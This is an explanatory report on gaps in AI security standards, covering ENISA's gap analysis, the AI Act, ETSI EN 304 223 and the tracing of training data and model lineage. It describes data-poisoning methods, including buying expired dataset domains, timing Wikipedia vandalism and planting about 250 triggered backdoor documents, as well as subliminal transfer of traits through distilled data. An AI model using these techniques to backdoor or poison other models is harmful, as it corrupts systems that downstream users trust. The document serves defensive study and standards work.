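# Gaps in AI security standards: tracing data and models, measuring robustness, and monitoring systems in use

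## What a security standard needs, and which gaps were found

Security standards for artificial intelligence set out what developers and operators must do to protect an AI system from attack and failure. Most are recent, and most borrow from older software standards, on the reasoning that an AI system is software too. This works well enough for access rights and security patches, but less well for duties specific to machine learning. The newer standards require developers to trace their data and models, show that a system withstands attack, and monitor it in use, but the committees writing them can name each of these duties more easily than they can define a test for whether a developer has met it.

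Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but a machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which a training program sets. The program runs through a collection of examples, the training data, and adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit the examples. Many developers start with a model that somebody else has trained and train it further on a smaller dataset for their own purpose, which is called fine-tuning. An inspector who opens the finished file finds numbers, with no indication of which examples produced them.

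Attackers can manipulate a model through its training data or its inputs. Data poisoning means altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly changed to make the model get it wrong. In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in a language model's input, perhaps inside a web page or e-mail that it has to process, to make it act against its intended use. A model can also become less accurate after launch without any attack, because of drift. Drift is a change over time in the inputs a system receives or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs.

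### Standards for organisations, systems and tests

ISO/IEC 27001, probably the best-known security standard, applies to organisations. To be certified, a company must run an information security management system, which means assessing its risks, choosing controls, making people responsible for them and checking that the work gets done. Certification doesn't show whether a particular product resists a particular attack. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), written for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, points out that compliance with ISO/IEC 27001 holds at the level of the organisation, while the right security measures depend on an analysis of the specific system.

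The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) raised a related objection in 2024 to relying on existing international work for the EU's AI Act. Its *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that this work tends to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act is about harm to individuals' health, safety and fundamental rights. The JRC wanted standards for systems and products to complement those for organisations.

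A standard sets requirements for a system, and each requirement needs a test method that tells an assessor how to check whether the system meets it. Committees often put requirements and test methods in separate documents. The common ISO/IEC drafting rules (2021) give the example of a series with vocabulary in the first part, requirements in the second and test methods in the third. If the committee has not yet written the third part, a reader can have a complete list of requirements but no way to check any of them.

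In a standards document, the verb shows how binding a provision is. "Shall" marks a requirement, which ISO/IEC define as "objectively verifiable criteria to be fulfilled", without deviation, by anyone who wants to claim conformance. "Should" marks a recommendation. *Writing World Class Standards*, a drafting guide from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), defines "should" a little more strictly, as something an implementer is expected to follow unless there is a strong reason not to. "May" gives permission. The difference matters in an audit, because a developer can ignore every "should" in a document and still claim to conform to it.

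A standard is not binding by itself, but a contract or a law can give it force. In the EU, the usual route is a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The JRC stressed that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot serve this purpose, and in 2024 most of the existing work on AI-specific threats was guidance.

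### What makes a requirement testable

On paper, the drafting rules are strict about vagueness. ISO/IEC allow only verifiable requirements and ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong" as subjective. They also forbid committees from specifying a product's stability or reliability if no known test can verify the claim in a reasonably short time. ETSI accepts that some tests are too expensive to run in practice, but expects every requirement to be testable in principle. Its guide gives the example of a requirement that equipment respond "immediately" to a service request, and changes this to "within 30ms" because "immediately" sets no time limit to test against.

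A testable requirement has four parts, and the repaired sentence supplies or implies all of them:

- a defined object: the equipment that receives the request;
- a defined property: the time it takes to respond;
- a repeatable procedure: send the request and time the answer, as often as necessary;
- an acceptance criterion, meaning the condition that the result must meet for a pass: 30 milliseconds or less.

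Ciphers are an example of the four parts in security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specified the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a method for scrambling data, in *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*. Anyone who programs it can check the result against published test vectors, which are worked examples with known answers. One of them, reproduced in CryptoHives' software library documentation, *NIST FIPS 197*, uses the key 2b7e1516 28aed2a6 abf71588 09cf4f3c and the plaintext 3243f6a8 885a308d 313198a2 e0370734. A correct program returns 3925841d 02dc09fb dc118597 196a0b32. If a single digit differs, the program is wrong, and different laboratories will reach the same conclusion.

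Even the AES standard contains only one or two test vectors for each key length, and Microsoft's *AES test vectors* warns that a small programming error could go undetected by them. It presents a longer test that chains a thousand encryptions together. NIST offers further vectors for informal checks but does not accept them as a substitute for its formal validation programme. Test vectors check whether a program computes AES correctly, but not whether AES itself resists attack. Confidence in its resistance comes from the competition that led NIST to select the cipher in 2000 and from the years of scrutiny since, so later implementers do not have to establish it themselves.

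The requirement "the model shall be robust" leaves its object unclear, because developers surround a model with filters and other software and retrain it from time to time, so a result for last month's weights may not hold for this month's. The property has to be defined against a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what they can change and what resources they have. A model may withstand small changes to the pixels of an image but fail when the image is rotated. The procedure is even harder to specify, since a tester can run attacks and count the successes, but a low count may only mean that the attacks were weak. The acceptance criterion depends on what the system is for. One successful attack in a hundred may or may not be tolerable, and an attacker with unlimited attempts needs only one success. A programmer who implements AES can rely on the strength of the algorithm,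 but each newly trained model has new weights, so its robustness has to be assessed again.

A committee in this position can justifiably set requirements for the developer's process. ISO/IEC prefer requirements on performance to requirements on design, so a standard for tables should set criteria for strength and stability rather than require four wooden legs. But they accept that performance tests can be complicated, expensive and slow, and that some products, such as pressure vessels, need an inspection of the manufacturing process. Many AI security requirements are of this second kind, and oblige the developer to assess threats, keep documents and carry out tests. An assessor can verify that the developer did these things, but that doesn't show whether the system is any safer as a result.

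### ENISA's gap analysis of 2023

In March 2023, Bezombes and colleagues reviewed how far published, draft and planned standards covered the security of machine learning. These standards came chiefly from the international bodies ISO and IEC and the European bodies ETSI, CEN and CENELEC.

They began with the fairly optimistic argument that, because AI is in essence software, general standards for information security and quality management can reduce many of its risks if somebody explains how to apply them. Their example was data poisoning, which is a form of data manipulation. Quality-assurance standards already contain measures against data manipulation, but an engineer who looks them up will not find poisoning mentioned. A guidance document could close that sort of gap.

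They did not think guidance could close certain other gaps. The one they described most fully concerns traceability, the ability to reconstruct from records where each dataset and model component came from and what was done to it. Standards such as ISO 9001 cover the traceability of processes, but the traceability of data and AI components through their life cycles "remains largely unaddressed", and they said this issue was relevant to most threats. Data comes from many sources, and developers transform and augment it. Models contain parts from third parties or open-source projects. Without records, a developer has little chance of finding out whether someone has poisoned the data, whether a picture of a dog is labelled "wolf", or whether the faces in a dataset leave out people with certain traits.

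The authors qualified this finding in their conclusions, where they wrote that traceability was largely unaddressed "in practice", although several standards and drafts covered it well, among them the draft of ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems and a draft series on data quality. This is hard to reconcile with their executive summary, where they wrote that existing standards seem not to address the traceability and lineage of data and AI components. (Lineage is the recorded chain of sources and transformations behind a dataset or a model.) Committees had probably begun to write traceability requirements while developers still lacked mature techniques for meeting them.

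According to the summary, existing standards also appeared to lack metrics "on, for example, robustness". The body of the analysis explains that machine-learning systems make mistakes even when nobody attacks them, which makes it difficult to tell an attack from an ordinary error. If users know the expected range of a classifier's precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that it catches), they can treat values outside that range as a possible sign of an incident. But this check is better at revealing massive attacks than specific ones. Bezombes and colleagues also judged that existing standards did not fully cover the metrics that trustworthy AI needs.

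They considered some techniques too immature to standardise. Areas of active research included adversarial examples, measuring and certifying robustness against them, and dealing with poisoning in machine-learning models. Committees could issue first documents, as ISO and IEC had done in 2021 with a technical report on the robustness of neural networks, but would probably have to keep revising them. They also complained about benchmarks, because research results were often not comparable, so it was not always clear what worked under what conditions. This is a serious obstacle for a standards committee, which would need a repeatable procedure to take over from the researchers.

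The summary of ENISA's analysis does not list monitoring among the missing subjects, although later discussions sometimes treat it as a third gap alongside traceability and robustness metrics. According to a later table in the analysis, all the major standards for security controls already cover event logging and the staff to analyse the logs. The difficulty with monitoring comes up in a discussion of continuous learning, where a system in operation retrains itself on the data it receives. An attacker can easily poison such a system because nobody can readily check the quality of the data in real time. A high-risk component of this kind would need continuous data validation, monitoring and risk assessment, and perhaps continuous certification. Bezombes and colleagues considered all of these conceptually feasible, but said that how to carry them out was still a matter of research. They added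 that people disagree on what counts as continuous learning, since nobody has fixed how often a developer must retrain a system for it to qualify.

The analysis also found no standards that adequately described the competences of organisations that audit, test and certify AI systems. It warned that assessors without the right skills could make bad assessments and even bias the market.

The paper is good evidence of what standards lacked in early 2023, but it predates most of the work on language models and cannot establish what is missing now. It is based on the 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Documents from outside the main bodies, especially drafts, were almost impossible to get, so the analysis of them was often based on titles alone. The paper's table of attacks covers evasion, poisoning, data and model theft, and denial of service, but not prompt injection.

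### The AI Act and EN 304 223

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, turned several of these subjects into legal duties for high-risk systems, meaning those that could do significant harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 10 covers data governance, Article 12 the automatic logging of events, Article 15 accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 72 monitoring after a provider has placed a system on the market. The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards.

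In *The risk of unreliable standards*, Casarosa (2024) thought that this left too much to the standards bodies, because the Act's own cybersecurity requirements lack detail. Part of her criticism seems overstated, because she read Article 15 as covering only the training of models, when even the 2021 proposal named adversarial examples, which are attacks on a model in use. Her broader complaint is more convincing, since a legal duty to reach an appropriate level of cybersecurity is no easier to test than "sufficiently strong".

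The JRC doubted that a general standard could prescribe how to measure robustness for every high-risk system. It said standards should instead set the criteria by which providers choose their own metrics and the conditions under which they run their tests. For security, it recommended objectives for the system as a whole, because protections for a single component, such as the model or a dataset, cannot be expected to work perfectly. Under this approach, providers would set much of the acceptance criterion themselves and would have to justify it. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards, and their draft on cybersecurity is numbered prEN 18282.

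ETSI finished first, but its document has a different legal standing and refers to the AI Act for information only. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, began as a technical specification in April 2025, and ETSI adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standard.

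EN 304 223 applies to AI models and systems, including deep neural networks and generative AI. It excludes systems that academics build purely for research and will not deploy. It assigns most duties to developers, who create or adapt a model; system operators, who deploy and maintain it; and data custodians, who control the data and its integrity. Its 13 principles follow the five phases of the life cycle.

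| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as function; 3. Threat evaluation and risk management; 4. Human responsibility |
| Secure development | 5. Tracking and protection of assets; 6. Infrastructure; 7. Supply chain; 8. Documentation of data, models and prompts; 9. Testing and evaluation |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communication with end-users and affected entities |
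| Secure maintenance | 11. Updates and patches; 12. Monitoring of behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Disposal of data and models |

Each principle has numbered provisions, which vary a good deal in how far an assessor could test them. Some provisions on tracing are concrete. Developers shall publish cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file) for the model components they pass on, so that a recipient can recompute the fingerprint and compare. Developers who use public training data shall also document where it came from and how they obtained it, because they are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. The most useful details, the address of each page and the date and time of collection, come under a "should", which makes them a recommendation rather than a requirement.

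On robustness, provision 5.1.2-2 obliges developers and operators to ensure that AI systems "are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks", along with unexpected inputs and system failure. This is a "shall" provision, but it specifies neither a threat model nor a threshold. Judged by ETSI's own drafting guide, it is as vague as a requirement that equipment respond immediately. The later provisions on testing only oblige developers and operators to have carried out tests, without setting a result that the system must reach. The guide does recommend working down from high-level requirements to detailed ones, so 5.1.2-2 could be defended as a general aim if later provisions supplied the detail. ETSI also acknowledges, under the principle on risk management, that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls people apply.

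ETSI has put more detail into two companion documents. TR 104 128 is a guide with implementation examples. It cannot contain requirements because it is a technical report, and ETSI allows requirements only in its normative documents. TS 104 216 covers conformance assessment. ETSI lists both as informative references, so a developer can claim conformance to EN 304 223 without using either.

The monitoring provisions also separate requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). System operators shall log what the system and its users do, to support investigations and repairs. They should analyse those logs for anomalies, security breaches and the effects of drift or poisoning, and should work with developers to track the system's performance over time. An operator who keeps complete logs but never analyses them therefore meets the mandatory requirements. The weaker verb may reflect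 the difficulty of the analysis, which is the subject of a separate NIST report, AI 800-4.

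## Tracing where training data came from

Tracing has to work in both directions. A developer who finds a strange document in a training dataset needs to trace it to its source, and one who hears that an attacker took over a website needs to find everything in the dataset derived from that site. Neither is difficult on the day of collection, but developers process data heavily before they train on it, and any processing step can break the link to the source.

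### From the web page to the training mix

Suppose a company is downloading web pages to fine-tune a language model that answers questions about home networking. Its crawler (the program that downloads the pages) should log each page's address, the date and time, and a hash of the bytes it received. Each page needs its own date because large collections take a long time to download. COYO-700M, a dataset of about 750 million captioned images, took nearly a year to collect, according to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023).

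The company then filters the pages with software that strips menus and adverts and discards pages that are in the wrong language or of poor quality. It should record which version of each filter ran and with what settings. It should also hash the cleaned text, which no longer matches the hash of the original page. Filtering software may cut long pages into passages and give them new identifiers. Unless the company keeps the list that matches passages to pages, nobody can use the crawler's log to trace a passage to its source.

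Deduplication removes repeated text. If the same set-up guide appears on forty websites, for example, a company might keep one copy and record only that copy's address. If it later learns that an attacker ran one of the other thirty-nine sites, a search for that site's address will find nothing, even though the attacker's text is in the dataset. The record should therefore list every address where the text appeared.

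Next, people label the examples, for instance by marking answers as correct or harmful. For each label, the company should store an identifier for the labeller, the version of the instructions and the time. If it merges several people's votes into one label without keeping the votes, it can no longer isolate the work of a single hostile or careless labeller. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom attackers could infiltrate, but that researchers have studied this route less.

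Augmentation makes new examples from existing ones. The company might have another language model rewrite each page as a question and answer. It then needs to record the parent document, the model and version that did the rewriting, and the prompt. Without the parent's identifier, a text search is unlikely to recover the link, because the new example may share no sentences with the original. Even public datasets are vague about this step. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most common generator of the synthetic datasets in its catalogue was "ChatGPT, version unspecified", which accounted for 15% of them.

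Finally, the company mixes its own data with datasets others have published and decides how often each should appear. It should record the version and share of each dataset, and the random seed that fixes the order. Training software commonly joins documents into long sequences of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) and drops their identifiers, so the company also needs an index that maps each sequence back to its documents.

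*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a lower minimum for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers should record the sources, collection method and licences of each part of the data, the policies for filtering and deduplication, and the dataset versions used in training, along with approvals and any exceptions for particular sources. An auditor could learn a lot from these records about how a company worked and who approved what. But the records would not show whether a particular page was in the data, since a deduplication policy doesn't identify which copy of a page was kept.

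### Lineage as a graph

A general format for such records has existed for years, and it has nothing to do with machine learning. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains the standards of the web, published PROV, a model for describing where things came from. It has three kinds of element:

- an entity is a thing with some fixed features, such as the stored copy of a web page, a cleaned passage or a whole dataset;
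- an activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities, as a crawl or a filtering run does;
- an agent is a person, organisation or program that bears responsibility for an activity or an entity.

PROV also defines the relations between them, such as "used", "wasGeneratedBy", "wasDerivedFrom" and "wasAssociatedWith". In the networking example, the crawl generated a page copy. The filtering run used that copy and generated a passage, and the rewriting step used the passage and generated a question with its answer. The company and its contractors are the agents. These statements form a directed graph, and people can follow its derivation links back to find an example's source or forward to find what a bad page has contaminated.

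PROV can also represent pages that change. It treats the page at a given address, whatever its contents, as one entity, and the page as it stood on 10 June as another, which is a specialisation of the first. A log that records only addresses identifies the general entity, not the specific version the company trained on.

PROV lets users decide how fine-grained the entities should be. A graph whose nodes are whole datasets can be complete but still not help anyone find a particular page. Engineers can automate some of the record-keeping, at least for work inside their own project. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) mentions MLflow2PROV, which extracts lineage from common machine-learning software with little extra effort. The tool cannot supply information missing from an outside source's records.

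### The training-data provisions of EN 304 223

EN 304 223 calls for much less than a full graph. Provision 5.2.4-2 requires developers to document the origin and use of public training data, and 5.2.4-2.1 recommends recording each page's URL and the date and time of collection. ETSI recommends these two fields so that developers can "identify whether a reported data poisoning attack was in their data sets". This purpose is specific enough that one can check whether the two fields are sufficient.

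Suppose a small website hosted a harmless guide to setting up a router when a crawler visited on 3 March. The owner later let the domain lapse, and an attacker bought it and served an altered guide from 20 May to 1 July. In September, a researcher publishes a report with the page's address, those dates and a hash of the altered guide. The company has one copy of the page, which its crawler collected on either 3 March or 10 June.

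| What the company recorded | If it collected the page on 3 March | If it collected the page on 10 June |
|---|---|---|
| URL | The page is in the dataset, in one version or the other | The same |
| URL and date | The copy predates the attack and is probably clean | The copy falls within the attack and is probably poisoned |
| URL, date and content hash | The hash differs from that of the altered file, which supports the date | The hash matches, so the company received the altered file |

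If the company has only the URL, it can't visit the page to check whether its copy contains the attacker's text, because the page has since changed again or gone offline. It has to treat the copy as suspect, and may throw out clean data or retrain a model unnecessarily. The date helps a good deal, but only if the researcher has the period right and the website served everyone the same text, which websites don't always do. A matching hash removes that doubt, but a mismatch is weaker evidence because a rotating advert changes the page's hash and leaves the attacker's text intact. A stored copy of the text is the best record because someone can read it, but it is also the most expensive.

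ETSI EN 304 223 requires only a URL and date for training data, since its duty to publish hashes covers model components but not training data. Provision 5.2.4-2 is also limited to public sources. Documenting the origins of fine-tuning data and human feedback is a separate recommendation, not a requirement, even though contractors often supply this data. Other provisions require developers to keep an audit trail that includes how datasets are managed over their life cycle, and to have tools for tracking and versioning their assets. A strict assessor might read these provisions as a duty to record lineage, while a lenient one could accept a folder of dated dataset files.

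### Small attacks on large datasets

The lapsed-domain attack comes from Carlini and colleagues. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Maintainers distribute them this way because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Carlini and colleagues noticed that some of the listed domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and serve new pictures. At 2023 prices, $60 bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, they bought six domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of a picture. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

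A dataset of this kind has two relevant dates, when the maintainer listed the picture and when the user downloaded it. If the user copies the maintainer's date into the documentation, it won't show when the picture was downloaded. Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers publish a hash of every picture along with its address, and six of the datasets now have them. But a picture no longer matches its hash once a website resizes or re-encodes it, which websites do all the time. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. A user who insisted on a match would lose over 60% of the images still available. Some hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can fool them.

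It also matters what the hash covers and whether anyone checks it. LAION-5B came with hashes of each image's web address and caption, but not of the image itself. Two older collections of face images included hashes of the images, but most of the popular download scripts ignored them. All three datasets would probably have met a standard that required only "hashes for training data".

Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which many text datasets take from periodic snapshots. If a vandal edits an article just before it is copied, moderators may undo the edit within minutes, but the snapshot keeps it. They estimate that an attacker could have got bad edits into 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot, leaving aside defences such as bans and limits on editing. Tracing is easier on Wikipedia than on the open web because Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit. The snapshot's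 date alone is not precise enough to show which version of an article was copied, since copying takes nearly a day and the snapshot does not include a time for each article. A developer who has kept the text can compare it with the article's history to look for the matching version.

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to attack language models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Earlier studies of pretraining expressed the amount of poisoned text as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that attacks on very large datasets would need impractical amounts. The team trained 72 models, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever it was given a certain trigger phrase. The attack failed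 with 100 documents but worked with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Bezombes and colleagues had warned that checking the quality of such large amounts of data by hand can become impossible, and these results give an idea of the scale. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean ones were about as long, the largest training set contained some 155 million documents, and an inspector who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2% chance of finding a poisoned one. A 95% chance would require reading nearly two million. Ordinary testing is unlikely to help either, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. So the developer may well learn of the attack from somebody else's report.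 If the report includes the trigger phrase, the developer can search the stored text for it to find the poisoned documents, then use source records to identify what else came from the same place.

The figure of 250 is not a general threshold. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour survives the further training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant, and in a related experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened it. Producing gibberish is also simple to learn. Still, the result counts against any traceability rule that exempts small sources, since an attacker may not need a large one.

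### Audits of public datasets

Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most commercial models, so the evidence on record-keeping comes from public datasets. In the largest effort, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning researchers and lawyers, examined 1,858 text datasets that developers use for fine-tuning (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023). On GitHub and Hugging Face, the main websites for sharing code, models and datasets, more than 70% of the licences were "unspecified". Of the Hugging Face licences analysed, 66% were labelled with a different category of use from the one the dataset's author had chosen, and the label was often more permissive. The auditors then searched papers, code repositories and websites by hand and reduced the unspecified share from 72% to 30%, so in many cases the information existed but nobody had passed it on.

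They suggested two reasons why developers neglect lineage. Attribution takes a lot of work at this scale, and naming sources can attract copyright claims.

The 2024 follow-up by Longpre, Singh and colleagues covered 3,916 text, speech and video datasets and compared each dataset's licence with the terms of its sources. By volume, 21% of the text had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% had at least one source that restricted commercial use, often because a company's language model had generated part of the text under terms that forbid using it to build competing products.

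These licence audits are also useful evidence about security, because notes on licence and origin usually sit in the same documentation and go missing together, although a wrong licence doesn't itself poison a model. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, followed the documentation further downstream, from datasets to models and applications. Of 152,246 models on Hugging Face, nearly all with at least one "like" from a user, they could link only 39,942 to a named training dataset, even when they counted datasets listed for the models they were derived from. Where a dataset came with a complete licence and copyright notice, 27.59% of the models trained on it kept the notice. By comparison, 74.2% of ordinary software applications on GitHub included both the text of their own licence and a copyright notice. One plausible explanation is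 that programmers, unlike model developers, have long-established conventions for licence files.

*Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) traces the origins of 83 popular datasets used in the later stages of language-model training. AI agents read documentation, papers and blog posts to identify each dataset's sources, and then the sources of those sources. The resulting graph has 430 datasets and 971 links. One dataset, Caco-1.3M, contained 37.95% of the questions in the mathematics benchmark Omni-Math, although Caco-1.3M's makers had not included Omni-Math as a source. The questions had come in through other datasets upstream. Presumably nobody intended this, but a poisoned example could get in the same way. The method relies on written records, so the graph omits any source that nobody mentioned. The agents can also invent links, so Li and colleagues sent doubtful ones to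 human reviewers.

### Attempts at a common format

If every supplier described its data in the same way, a developer could assemble a lineage graph without having to investigate each dataset's origins. Several groups have proposed formats for such descriptions, mostly for purposes other than finding poisoned data.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, published version 1.0 of its Data Provenance Standards in 2024. The standards define metadata fields for a dataset, including its issuer, the date and method of generation, and the uses that the licence and any consent allow. One field points to the metadata of any source datasets, which would supply the links that Li and colleagues had to reconstruct. The format suits companies that buy data from other companies. Because it describes each dataset as a whole, a developer could use it to identify the supplier of a piece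 of data, but not the page it came from.

ISO/IEC 5259, a series on data quality for machine learning that Bezombes and colleagues saw in draft, began to be published in 2024. It sets out how an organisation should manage and measure data quality, and treats traceability as one of many characteristics of good data. It doesn't prescribe a file format for lineage, so two companies could both follow it and still be unable to read each other's records automatically.

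The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, has a standard for tracing individual files. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record to a picture or video, with a hash of the content and a list of edits. This could solve the problem of the resized pictures, because a compatible program would record the resizing and link the new file to the old one. But most pictures on the web have no such record, and many websites remove it when a user uploads a file.

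The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Providers name the large public datasets they used, describe their crawlers and the period of collection, and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer. The summary is mainly for people who want to exercise their rights, such as copyright holders, and a list of the biggest sources is a reasonable compromise for them. The summary is close to useless for checking a report of poisoning. If an attacker places 250 documents on a few cheap domains, those domains will probably not be in the top 10%, and a list of domains does not show which pages a developer took, or when.

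### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Developers treat the choice and proportions of their training data as a trade secret, often with good reason, since a competitor could copy them. The usual reply is that records can be complete without being public. The AI Act already takes this approach to some extent, since the public summary is general but the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, can request documentation of where the data came from and how the provider curated it.

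Security is also a reason to keep detailed records private. In the attack Carlini and colleagues described, attackers needed no inside knowledge because the maintainers had published the list of addresses, which attackers could use to find domains worth buying. This argument is weaker for image lists published with hashes, provided that users check the hashes. But if a developer crawls the same websites again for its next model, publishing the full list would still give attackers targets.

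Privacy is harder to deal with. A company that stores every page it collected also stores the personal data on those pages, perhaps for as long as the model is in use. It could delete the text after a fixed period and keep only the address, date and hash. However, addresses sometimes contain names, and anyone can recover a short item, such as a phone number, from its hash by trying every possibility. But when someone asks a company to delete their data, the company needs lineage records to find all the copies and everything derived from them.

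Recording each item's address, time and hash at collection is less expensive than it might seem, because the crawler already has all three and hashes need little storage. LAION-5B lists five billion pictures, which would take up several hundred terabytes. A standard hash is 32 bytes long, so hashes for all of them would need 160 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the space. Recording these basic fields also avoids the expense of keeping the full content and the work of reconstructing lineage years later, which the Data Provenance Initiative did by hand.

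If developers disclose their training data only to auditors, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model cannot check the original data when it hears that a website was poisoned. It has to ask the developer or trust that an auditor has looked. If the developer offers to answer such questions, an attacker could also ask and find out whether the developer had collected a poisoned page. Auditors see only the records the developer chooses to show them, and proving that the model was trained on that data requires a different kind of evidence.

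## Tracing models and their components

Developers often adapt models that others have already adapted, so the makers of a product may not know which model theirs descends from. According to ETSI's *Traceability of AI Models* (2024), a technical report begun as SAI-010, a model's successors can inherit its defects, so recording its lineage helps engineers diagnose faults. If a researcher finds a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input) in a popular model, that model's descendants may have it too, but the people running them can act on the warning only if they know that their model descends from the affected one.

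### How one model derives from another

Full fine-tuning may change every weight slightly. An adapter is cheaper. In the most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the software adds to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

Here r, the rank, is the narrow dimension of B and A, and α is a scaling constant. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, and a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Developers can publish the adapter as a small separate file or add it to W permanently.

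Merging combines the weights of several models with the same structure, for example by averaging them. Quantisation rounds each weight to fewer bits, perhaps from 16 to 4, so the model fits on cheaper hardware. In distillation, the developer has an existing model (the teacher) answer many prompts and trains another model (the student) to imitate the answers, without copying any weights.

| Method | File hash | Flaws of the original model |
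|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | New | Often survive, since the new examples may never touch them |
| Adapter | The base file keeps its hash and the adapter has its own | Remain in the base; the adapter can add others |
| Merging | New | Can come from any parent, perhaps in a weaker form |
| Quantisation | New | Mostly remain, since the model behaves almost as before |
| Distillation | New | Can pass through the teacher's answers |

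Hashes are a poor way to find related models because a hash changes completely if one bit of the file changes. Even saving the same weights in another file format produces a new hash. Quantisation is a partial exception because the rounding is usually deterministic. Anyone who has the original model and the same software and settings can repeat the rounding and compare the results.

### Traits hidden in generated data

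A developer using distillation can read the teacher's answers and throw out anything objectionable, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on whether this makes distillation the safest of these methods. In the main experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), Cloud's team instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone, and the student developed a preference for owls. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning, and when the team fine-tuned the preference into the teacher instead of putting it in the prompt.

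Harmful traits could pass from teacher to student by the same route as a fondness for owls. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that a student is likely to pick up malicious traits from a teacher fine-tuned to have them, and that the effect persists after filtering for proper formatting.

Blank and colleagues repeated the experiment on two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4b, to find out how numbers can carry a preference. They removed every visible reference to the trait from the teacher's output, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model (the student) on 10,000 examples, and asked it 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" They also looked at the activations, the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it reads. Telling the teacher that it loves cats shifts its activations in a fairly constant direction, which researchers call a steering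 vector. When the team cancelled this shift while the teacher was writing its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they added the vector to the teacher's activations instead of giving it the instruction, the student still acquired the preference.

The proposed explanation is that the vector makes the model talk about cats and also changes which numbers it chooses. The changes in the numbers mean nothing to a human reader and depend on that particular model's weights. A student model with the same starting weights can best reproduce the numbers by learning the vector, so it also acquires the liking for cats.

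The effect has several limits. Some animals never transferred, including raccoons and giraffes in the Qwen tests, where the vector failed to change the model's stated preference. Blank and colleagues saw the effect with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning, and only with an adaptive optimiser (training software that scales the update to each weight separately). They say traits usually don't transfer between different models because part of the signal is model-specific. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* reports no transfer between different base models, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits did transfer when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. Choosing a teacher from another model family probably reduces the risk, but a developer can't rely on it.

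Reading the data won't reveal the problem. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) say in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that standard auditing would miss the signal, but they found a possible way to detect it. They computed the direction in which data from a steered teacher would push a model during training, and this correlated with the teacher's steering vector. An auditor would probably still need to know which trait or teacher to suspect.

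The company from the last section, which had a language model rewrite web pages as questions and answers about home networking, was in effect using that model as a teacher. Even if the original pages were harmless and the company logged their addresses and dates perfectly, the new model could still pick up a trait from the rewriting model. This is another reason to record the rewriting model's name and version.

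### Hashing and signing a model

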